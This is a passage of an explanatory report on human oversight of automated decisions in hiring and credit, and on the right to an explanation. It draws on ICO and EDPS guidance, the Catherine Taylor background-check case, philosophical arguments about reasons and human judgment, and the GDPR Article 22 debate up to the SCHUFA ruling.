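# Human oversight of automated decisions and the right to an explanation, in hiring and other high-stakes settings

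## What human oversight and explanation are meant to do

Automated decision-making means using software to wholly or largely decide questions about individual people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a welfare payment. The software may learn its rules from past data or apply rules that a person wrote. Employers, banks and public offices use it because it is fast and treats identical inputs identically. It also makes mistakes, and the people affected often do not know that software was involved.

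Lawmakers and companies usually offer two safeguards for automated decisions: a human who can step in and an explanation for the person affected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS adds that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Much depends on the person's place in the decision process, what they can see and what they are there to do.

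### One application, from upload to offer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, questioned employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Employers in this situation (the "deployers" of a tool) typically buy software from a specialist developer and use it at the start of the hiring process.

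Suppose an applicant uploads her CV and parsing software turns it into fields such as employers, dates and qualifications. The software makes no decision about her, but later stages may use only these fields, so a qualification it misses will stay missing unless a recruiter opens the original file.

Screening comes next, often through yes/no questions that recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the candidate has the right to work in the UK or holds the required qualification. If she gives a disqualifying answer, the software rejects her application without human involvement. The ICO does not count this as a "decision" in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. If she ticked the wrong box by mistake, a recruiter could reinstate her only by looking through the rejected applications.

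If she passes, software scores and ranks her on her CV, her written answers, a psychometric test or a behavioural game. It usually produces a "fit" score, based on weights the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability. At this stage the software formally only advises a hiring manager, who looks at the scores on a dashboard and picks who goes forward. In a case from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, an employer's tool sorted candidates into red, amber and green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the green candidates, reviewed some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated, so the same tool can support a human decision about one candidate and make an automated decision about another.

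Our applicant may then get an automated one-way interview, in which she records answers to set questions and software scores the recording. A recruiter could watch the recording too, but some applicants never make one. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different interview formats. Compared with a group that faced no interview, the one-way interview cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points. A live online interview cut it by 17 points, though this figure is less certain because only 94 applicants were in the live group. Applicants who drop out are not on any list of rejections, so a human who reviews rejections will not find them.

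People generally take over at the shortlist and the offer, when they meet the remaining candidates, compare them and negotiate. By then most of the 10,000 applicants are no longer in the process. The ICO found that employers tend to automate the early stages, before any direct human contact, so people give most of their attention to the candidates who are doing well.

### How common the tools are

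SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These percentages are approximate, because the data are unweighted and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter AI in recruiting is probably higher than the share of employers who use it.

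Other estimates are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a poll of 1,000 American human resources employees in March 2026, put the share of employers that use AI in hiring decisions at 73%. MyPerfectResume sells CV-writing help, and it polled only people involved in hiring and workforce decisions. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of American firms, and 94 to 98% of the Fortune 500, use AI in hiring. The estimates vary partly because of who answers and what counts as "using AI", which can include both scheduling interviews and rejecting applicants.

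None of these surveys establishes how often software makes the final decision. The ICO approached 37 employers it thought likely to use automated recruitment. Most thought they were probably not making automated decisions, but the ICO concluded in its *Introduction* that 16 of the 37 probably were. Because the ICO chose likely users and relied on voluntary answers, that proportion cannot be applied to British employers in general. The disagreement does suggest that an employer's description of its process is weak evidence of whether a person or the software decides.

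### Where the human stands

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect, according to what happens when the person does nothing.

When a human is in the loop, each decision waits for a person to act, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A manager who must click before any candidate advances or leaves can stop every decision. But routine sign-off also meets this definition. The manager who glanced at the red candidates was in the loop, and the ICO still found no meaningful human involvement. For review to be meaningful, the reviewer also needs the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

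When a human is on the loop, the software acts by default while a person monitors it and can halt or change its output. If rejection emails go out at midnight unless a recruiter pulls one, the recruiter is on the loop. Pulling an email and inviting the candidate instead is an override, a human decision that departs from the software's output. A recruiter who reads a monthly log can lower the pass mark for the next intake, but her review comes too late to help the people the software has already turned away.

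Review on request starts after the decision, and only if the person affected asks. UK data protection law, for example, entitles people to human intervention and a chance to contest significant automated decisions. The reviewer may replace the result in that one case. The main weakness is that people may not know to ask. Most of the privacy notices the ICO examined were too general to tell candidates properly how employers were processing their information, and many employers had not recognised that they were making automated decisions. In hiring, someone else may also have the job by the time the review ends.

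Psychologists and hiring managers often help configure the score. The ICO does not accept this work alone as human involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any particular candidate applies.

The right position for a given use depends partly on the stakes. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere.

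### Four jobs for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, an American law review article, distinguish several roles a human can have alongside an algorithm, including correcting it, protecting the dignity of the person affected and securing accountability. They criticize policymakers for treating a human and a machine together as the sum of their parts. In decisions about employment, credit and benefits, four functions recur, and an arrangement can perform one well while failing at another.

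The most familiar purpose of human oversight is catching errors. A person can notice that there is a good reason for a career gap, or make an exception when a rule clearly gives the wrong result. Crootof and colleagues accept this but point out that people are also inconsistent, biased and prone to fatigue, and that a badly designed pairing of person and machine can combine human slowness with machine rigidity. Oversight can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when an AI tool gave them incorrect suggestions.

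The reviewer may also be a worse judge than the software. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the tool's interview scores were generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' employment and seniority a year later as the recruiters' scores. Getting a job is different from doing it well, and the researchers compared the tool with recruiters working separately, so the result is only weak evidence about how a recruiter would do when correcting the tool. But it does mean that more overrides won't necessarily reduce errors, because the reviewer has to pick out the cases where the software is wrong.

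Human oversight can also be meant to show respect for the person affected, which is a separate purpose from reducing errors. On one view, a decision about somebody's livelihood should be made by someone who can understand what it means to that person, whatever the error rate. A manager who reads an application attentively serves this purpose even if she ends up agreeing with the score. A monthly audit of rejection rates may catch far more errors, but it doesn't serve this purpose because nobody considers each applicant's case.

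Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of control. In an example from the EDPS, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

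Responsibility can even make people less likely to correct errors. According to the EDPS, operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. For example, a manager who hires someone against the system's score may be blamed if the new employee fails, whereas if she had followed the score, she could have cited it in her defense.

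The remaining job of human oversight is to hear challenges, which means listening to the person's account and being able to change the result. Applicants often have information that neither the software nor the manager could have, such as that the dates on file are wrong or that an assessment game froze halfway through. Many of the employers in the ICO's exercise had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, including some kind of human intervention, even where nobody had seriously looked at the low scorers beforehand. Such procedures may work well for applicants who complain, but they don't correct the errors in everyone else's cases.

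### What an explanation contains, and who needs it

A hypothetical tool scores written answers and a game out of 100 each, multiplies the scores by 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, adds them and passes anyone who reaches 65. This description is a system-level explanation, the kind that covers how a tool works in general, including its inputs, weights and purpose.

Our applicant scored 70 on her answers and 40 on the game. Her total was 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 42 + 16 = 58, so the tool rejected her. This is a decision-level explanation because it gives the reason for one person's result.

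A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. She would have reached 65 with a game score of 57.5 and the same written answers, or with about 82 on the written answers and the same game score. Both explanations are true, and whoever writes the rejection letter chooses which one she reads. Neither shows whether the game measures anything the job requires. Commercial tools may also combine many more inputs in ways other than simple addition. When they do, someone has to estimate how much each input contributed, and the estimate can be wrong.

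The applicant needs to know that software took part in the decision, and enough about her own case to spot a false input and decide whether a challenge is worth the trouble. Her score of 40 on the game is useful if she remembers the game freezing, but the weights alone don't help her much.

A reviewer needs an explanation before she acts. The EDPS recommends that systems give operators a clear rationale and a confidence score, which indicates how reliable an output is. She also needs enough information to disagree with the output, because a reviewer who sees only "58, reject" can do little more than agree or guess. In the ICO's example of acceptable practice, the recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with access to the CVs, before deciding.

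Regulators look for patterns and for proof. The ICO received privacy notices, records of data processing and impact assessments, which set out the risks of that processing, and some employers demonstrated their tools. Letters to individuals cannot replace this evidence. Even if all 9,900 unsuccessful applicants received a perfect account of their own scores, none could tell from it whether more women than men had failed the game. Finding that out requires a bias audit, which compares selection rates or scores across groups.

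### The nine cases

The cases begin with a job refused over a false record and the moral question of whether decision-makers owe people reasons. They then cover two credit-score disputes before the EU's highest court, drivers dismissed by software, and officials in Poland and Pennsylvania who could overrule a score. Experiments show how far people correct a biased hiring tool, and a worked calculation tests whether the explanation of a rejection is true. The remaining cases are the hiring rules of New York, California and Colorado, the lawsuits against the software companies Workday and Eightfold, and the oversight rules of the EU AI Act.

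## A job refused over a false record, and whether people are owed reasons

Some years before 2011, Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for a job at her local Red Cross and received a rejection letter. The letter came with a copy of her file at ChoicePoint, a company that sold background information on people. *Little-known firms tracking data used in credit scores* (Mui, 2011), a Washington Post investigation, reports that the file listed charges of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. Taylor says the charges belonged to another woman with the same name and date of birth.

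Taylor's problems continued after she saw the file. At least ten companies, she found, were selling reports with the false information, and it took her four years to find a job. When she offered to help with her daughter's Girl Scout troop, a background check turned up a charge against yet another woman, Cathy Taylor, and the troop barred her from helping. Mui relies mostly on Taylor's account. LexisNexis, whose parent company had bought ChoicePoint, did not respond to questions about the case.

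Other applicants had similar trouble. An Associated Press investigation (2011) described background checks that nobody examined for errors "that would be obvious to human eyes". EPIC (2016), an American privacy group, filed a brief supporting a man who lost a job because a LexisNexis report wrongly gave him a criminal record.

Taylor's story is best known from *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, which describes a different refusal. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts that Taylor failed an automated background check when she sought federal housing assistance, and that the mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. When the Red Cross refused her, Taylor learned of the error from a document, while at the housing office a person found it, so her two refusals are a good test of the arguments for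 each safeguard.

### Why an applicant might have a right to reasons

Taylor could dispute the drug charges only because she had seen them. Beyerstein calls her lucky in *Shadowy "Fourth Bureau" Mines Consumer Data*, although American law generally requires employers to send applicants a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them because of it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law requires. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she follows T. M. Scanlon in defining a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. Such limits are a burden, so each must pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

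The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's own interests to decision-makers and to navigate their rules. Before a decision, a person needs to know the rules and what generally helps people satisfy them. An applicant who learns that a kitchen requires a hygiene certificate can get one. After a decision, she needs to know which rule the employer applied and why the employer thought it appropriate, so that she can object to any mistake. Vredenburgh adds that people also need reasons to influence the rules themselves, which is why American agencies publish their reasons for a proposed rule when they invite comments.

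Planning ahead depends partly on being able to correct mistakes. It makes little sense to spend two years on a qualification if an employer can then reject you because of somebody else's criminal record and you have no way to correct the error.

Vredenburgh thinks this interest is especially important in institutions that are hard to avoid and hierarchical, where some people have authority over others and no single person knows all the rules or all the facts. Most people need an employer, even though anyone can turn down a particular one. She illustrates the problem with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can neither obey the law nor defend himself because nobody will tell him what the law is or what he has done.

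But does the rejected applicant need an explanation, or would evidence of wrongdoing be enough? Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

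The complaint was filed even though Behm never received an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants in his position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns only that her credit score counted against her may assume that this is normal. If the employer also has to say that it treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, she can dispute that claim, which Vredenburgh doubts is true.

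The cost test is harder to pass. An explanation that most people can follow may leave out whatever mattered in their case, and one tailored to each person may cost the decision-maker too much. Vredenburgh would require only a general account of the rules and the reasons for them, and would give people free access to experts, like the caseworkers who help welfare claimants. These experts see many cases, so they can notice patterns that no single claimant could. She also points to an Australian welfare scheme that estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could work out what had gone wrong without individual explanations.

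The general explanation that Vredenburgh offers in answer to the cost problem would not have helped Taylor. A rule against hiring people with drug charges may be defensible, but the mistake was in a fact about her. She needed to hear that the employer had applied the rule to her because of a particular charge. The right Vredenburgh defends can cover this, since she wants decision-makers to be able to say why a rule applied.

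She also claims less about hiring than her title suggests. She takes no position on how many labour-market decisions require an explanation, and she regards a single credit decision as higher-stakes than one employer's decision about an application. That comparison is less convincing when many employers buy the same data. If ten firms sell the same false record, an applicant faces something closer to one large decision than a series of small ones.

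Most of Vredenburgh's argument does not depend on how good human reviewers are. An applicant has to know the rules to prepare for a job, whether a person or a program will apply them. But correcting a mistake requires someone to hear the complaint and judge it correctly. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation cannot overturn a decision where there is no appeals process.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations. An explanation helps people to advocate for themselves only if it is true and others can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. A company looking for a head of research, for instance, may work out what it wants by meeting the candidates.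 If it had to commit to criteria that outsiders could verify, it might choose someone worse. Where people do have a claim to a detailed explanation, Cordasco and Véliz base it on legality, fairness and trust.

This is a serious problem for a right that is supposed to cover every appointment, but it does little to weaken Taylor's claim. The question of whether the charges were hers had a definite answer, and checking it would have improved the decision.

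### Why the decider might have to be human

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a reason for wanting a person at the housing office. He argues from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. A written rule and a model trained on past data both treat people alike if they match on the recorded features. The designer can add more features but cannot list in advance everything that might matter. A person can hear about a circumstance nobody foresaw and see that it is relevant.

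Taylor's record was wrong, and a program that compared middle names, addresses or social security numbers might have told the two women apart without anyone using judgment. Individual justice matters more for the other Catherine Taylor, whose charges were real. Suppose prosecutors had dropped the charges, or the charges were fifteen years old and the job was answering the phone. The record would be accurate and the rule would apply, yet it might still be wrong to reject her. Better matching wouldn't help, because somebody has to decide whether the charges should count.

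Judgment of this sort makes decisions less consistent. A manager who excuses an old charge for one applicant may hold a similar charge against the next, and neither applicant will know. The argument from individual justice therefore depends on reviewers being able to recognise the cases that deserve an exception, and not just making exceptions for people they like.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), writing in the *Fordham Law Review*, object to the common defense of automated decisions that humans are flawed too. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Automated decisions also rely too much on what can be quantified, which changes the decision itself. For example, a care home that wants kind staff may end up hiring those who score best on a questionnaire about kindness. But Solove and Matsumi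 also say that humans often do badly at reviewing algorithmic output. If both points are right, they support having a person decide from the start more than having a person check the software's decision at the end.

Other people object to being judged by a machine even if it is accurate. Huq cites a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues in which some participants thought it unfair in itself for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. One participant's complaint about "reducing a human being to a percentage" gave the study its title. Findings like this show how people feel but don't establish that anyone has wronged them. Those feelings may also change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may come to prefer decisions by AI, at least in government.

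The moral version of the objection appeals to respect for the person. If a Red Cross manager had read Taylor's application carefully, believed the false record and rejected her, he would have made a bad mistake, but he would not have failed to respect her. Evidence that people judge less accurately than software therefore doesn't refute the claim about respect. The claim does depend on reviewers paying attention, so an employer that gives them a few seconds per candidate can't appeal to it.

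### Huq's alternative

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects all four grounds he considers for a general right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions are badly reasoned or not individualized enough, and that automation harms society more widely. He restricts his argument to decisions by the state, so it applies directly to Taylor's housing application but only by analogy to the Red Cross. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks. People design the software, so disputes about a "human decision" are really about when humans take part.

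On accuracy, he gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was good at locating dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped the tool and went back to having people choose where to look. They found defective pipes at a far lower rate, so more of those pipes stayed in place.

Appeals to a human can also make decisions worse. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines an algorithm that grades students. If most of the complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, flawed human reviewers may raise those grades.

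Whether appeals reduce mistakes in hiring depends on who appeals as well as on how good the reviewer is. In an invented example, software rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and 100 people appeal, including 10 of the 50. The reviewer gets 80% of the appeals right in each group. She reverses 8 of the 10 wrongful rejections but also 18 of the 90 correct ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 50 − 8 + 18 = 60. If 40 of the 100 appeals came from wrongly rejected applicants instead, she would correct 32 mistakes and make 12 new ones, and the total would fall to 30.

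Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a tool calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% repay. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines away from decisions that require moral judgment, and from those where the outcome that matters has no measurable proxy. If there is no good measure of job performance, he says, employers should stop using machines to evaluate it.

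Taylor's case partly supports him. The official at the housing office corrected one decision, while ten or more companies went on selling the false record. A legal duty to match people on more than a name and a birthday would have protected everyone with a common name, including those who never saw their files.

In the *Psyche* essay, Huq describes his right as less a claim to a correct decision than a claim to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument, which can still make errors. LexisNexis told the Post that complaints led it to change less than 0.2% of its background reports. The true error rate is probably higher, since people can't complain about reports they don't know about. But even at 0.2%, a million reports would include 2,000 false ones. If a regulator accepted that rate, Huq's right would be satisfied for all 2,000 people, even though their reports showed somebody else's criminal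 record.

That seems too little when a person could settle the matter in minutes by comparing two files. Huq doesn't rule out individual appeals. He wants review to focus on the tool's overall performance as well as on single cases, and a government could require both. His argument is strongest against human review of predictions, such as who will do well in a job, because reviewers may be worse at this than the software, but it is much weaker against correcting a factual error.

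### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues question whether software should have to explain more than people do. A recruiter can't inspect the processes in her own brain, and the reasons she gives for rejecting somebody may be ones she thought of afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators overestimate how transparent people are and hold algorithms to a standard that no human meets. People justify what they do by talking about beliefs, aims and reasons, and aren't expected to describe how their brains work. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of software should work at a similar level and leave out its internal architecture.

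Vredenburgh can accept nearly all of this. The right she defends also applies to opaque human bureaucracies, and it mostly requires disclosing the rules and the case for them, not the decision-maker's private motives. If the Red Cross had relied on a filing clerk who mixed up the two women, Taylor would have needed the same information. So the double-standard argument counts against demands for source code or a full account of a neural network, but not against the demand for reasons.

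There is also a case for holding software to a somewhat higher standard than people, because one recruiter's mistake usually stays with one employer, while a data broker's mistake can follow a person to every employer that buys the record. Vredenburgh adds that explanations of algorithms can be cheap to produce, which weakens the objection that they cost too much. But she acknowledges that a simplified account of a complicated model can mislead people into thinking they understand it. Human rationalisations can mislead in the same way, but that is hardly a reason to accept misleading explanations from either people or software.

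### From having reasons to using them

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right to challenge significant decisions by AI, as EU data protection law already does. They model this right on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes something important from them. On this view, an explanation is a means of challenging a decision, so a notice contains enough if the person can use it to do that. Taylor needed to know the charge and its source. A breakdown of how the employer weighted her work experience would not have helped her. Metikoš and van Domselaar take a similar approach to AI in courtrooms in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), basing rights to explanation on the values of contestation.

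The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who exercise governing power must do so in a way the public can know about and challenge. On his view, people who never apply for housing assistance still have a stake in knowing how the government allocates it. This argument, like Vredenburgh's point about planning ahead, does not depend on how well reviewers perform.

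A right to contest depends on the reviewers, but also on how the law is written. Kaminski and Urban classify systems of contestation by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. In Taylor's case, a procedure alone might have let her send in a form and wait for an answer. A precise rule could have required the Red Cross to keep the job open for a fixed number of days while somebody checked the charge, and a substantive right could have forbidden it to reject her over another person's record.

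Taylor would also have needed a remedy that reached the companies selling the data. The first rejection letter gave her an explanation, and she hired a lawyer, settled one case and was about to go to trial in another, but the errors persisted. "I can't be the watchdog all the time," she told Mui. *Congress must address activities of the "fourth bureau"* (2011), a Consumer Reports letter to the Senate about companies like ChoicePoint, pointed out that people cannot ask to correct files they don't know exist. Kaminski and Urban propose their right as an addition to regulation of whole systems, and Taylor's experience is a good reason to want both.

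## Two credit scores before the EU's highest court

Kaminski and Urban want Americans to have a right to challenge AI decisions. People in the EU already have one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data there since May 2018. Article 22 restricts automated decisions about people, and Article 15 entitles people to information about how those decisions are made. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much either article requires. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what EU law means, settled part of the disagreement in two cases about credit scores. Both cases matter for hiring, because a vendor that sells candidate scores to employers is in much the same position as an agency that sells credit scores to banks.

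### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to" decisions that software makes alone, including by profiling them, if the decisions have legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affect them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The rule therefore applies only if there is a decision, software makes it alone and the consequences are serious. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples of legal effects. Other significant effects are harder to define. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, mentions automatic refusals of online credit applications and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention", so automated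 rejection of job applicants is one of the few uses that the drafters named. An employer can't escape the rule by having somebody approve every score without looking, because the human involvement has to be meaningful. Courts have worked out what counts as meaningful mainly in cases about drivers.

The phrase "right not to be subject to" in Article 22(1) is ambiguous. It could mean that software may decide unless the person objects, or that software must not decide unless an exception applies. The difference is large in hiring, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't object. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines, and the Court of Justice later took the same view.

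Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Employers will mostly try to rely on the contract exception. The Working Party's guidelines describe a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. The Working Party thought automated shortlisting might be necessary in that case. The example fits the ICO's company with 10,000 applications a year fairly well, but not a small firm whose manager could read 30 CVs in an afternoon. Consent is a weaker basis because it must be freely given, and an applicant can hardly give it freely if she thinks refusing will lose her the job.

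If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the person have a human step in, give her side and challenge the result. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards. Article 22(4) allows these decisions to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

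Where an exception applies, Article 22 is closer to a right to human review on request than to a right to a human decision, as people often describe it. A large employer that needed automated shortlisting could let software reject 9,000 people and satisfy Article 22(3) by having a person review the applications of those who complain.

### Where the word "explanation" appears

An applicant needs to know what happened before she can complain sensibly. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can ask a controller, the body that decides why and how to use her data, whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked, whether they collect the data from her or get it from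 somebody else.

Neither these articles nor Article 22 contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, in a list of safeguards that also includes human intervention and the chance to challenge the decision. Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

Most of this is older than the GDPR. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a right not to be subject to automated individual decisions and a right to know the logic behind them. Rijo traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing assessments of human behaviour solely on automated processing.

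### The argument over a right to an explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a "right to explanation". Their paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, was aimed at computer scientists. Machine-learning models can predict well by combining many inputs in ways that are hard to describe. Goodman and Flaxman argued that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could tell which inputs mattered most, or whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority. They saw the law as a challenge for industry and an opportunity for researchers to build models that were easier to explain.

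Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of a system from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a decision, a controller can only explain the system, because there is no result yet.

They then checked the provisions that might contain a right to have a specific decision explained. Article 22(3) lets people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but it doesn't mention an explanation. The European Parliament had wanted to put an explanation in the binding text, but the legislators left it in the recital, which suggests that they omitted it deliberately. Articles 13 and 14 require notices that controllers typically give when they obtain the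 data, before any decision. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording matches that of Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

On this reading, the applicant who scored 70 on her written answers and 40 on the game could learn that the tool weights them at 0.6 and 0.4, but she would have no right to learn that her game score led to her rejection. Wachter and her colleagues wanted people to see how weak this protection was, and proposed ways to strengthen it.

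Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right later in 2017, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and should at least enable her to exercise her rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explanations of a system can be separated from explanations of a decision as neatly as Wachter and her colleagues supposed. Someone who knows the complete rule and her own inputs can work out her result, as the applicant can if she learns the weights and her two scores.

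That reply works best for simple tools. If a model has thousands of interacting inputs, a complete description would let a computer reproduce the decision but wouldn't help the applicant understand it. Selbst and Powles could answer that such a description isn't meaningful to her, so the controller hasn't done what Article 15 requires. Their case depends more on the word "meaningful" than on the claim about systems and decisions.

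Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They used "legibility" to mean transparency combined with comprehensibility, and argued that it should cover both how a controller designed its algorithm and how it uses it. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22, and argued that a decision could count as solely automated even if a human was nominally involved. They accepted that trade secrets might limit what people could see, but thought EU law generally favoured data protection when the two conflicted.

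By 2018, the disagreement among scholars had narrowed to how much to read into the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Nobody disputed that Recital 71 mentioned an explanation but wasn't binding. The Court of Justice did not settle the matter until 2025. Before that, it had to resolve the more basic question of who had made the decision.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

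SCHUFA is a German company that collects records about people's finances, uses them to estimate how likely each person is to make future payments, and sells the scores. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a person the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries OQ believed were wrong.

SCHUFA disclosed OQ's score and outlined how it calculated scores. It would not say which information it used or how much weight it gave each item, because it regarded this as a trade secret. SCHUFA added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under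 Article 22.

The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's position on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The position was a natural one, since a company that puts someone's chance of repayment at 60% has not itself refused them a loan.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, and the Court of Justice concluded that the score itself significantly affected the person. A credit agency therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person.

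The Court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap when a lender and an agency split a decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not use Article 15(1)(h) against SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. OQ could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score, so OQ could be left without a useful explanation from either company.

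This reasoning makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what other companies do. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another uses the score as one item in a long interview, the same number may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank and advice when it sends it to the second. SCHUFA can't tell which by examining its own software, so it has to find out how its customers use the scores or treat every score as a decision. This is awkward for the agency, but SCHUFA is better placed to ask its customers than OQ was to find out how SCHUFA's formula worked.

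The Court confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It did not declare credit scoring illegal, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether Germany's scoring law qualified as an authorisation.

### What follows for a candidate score

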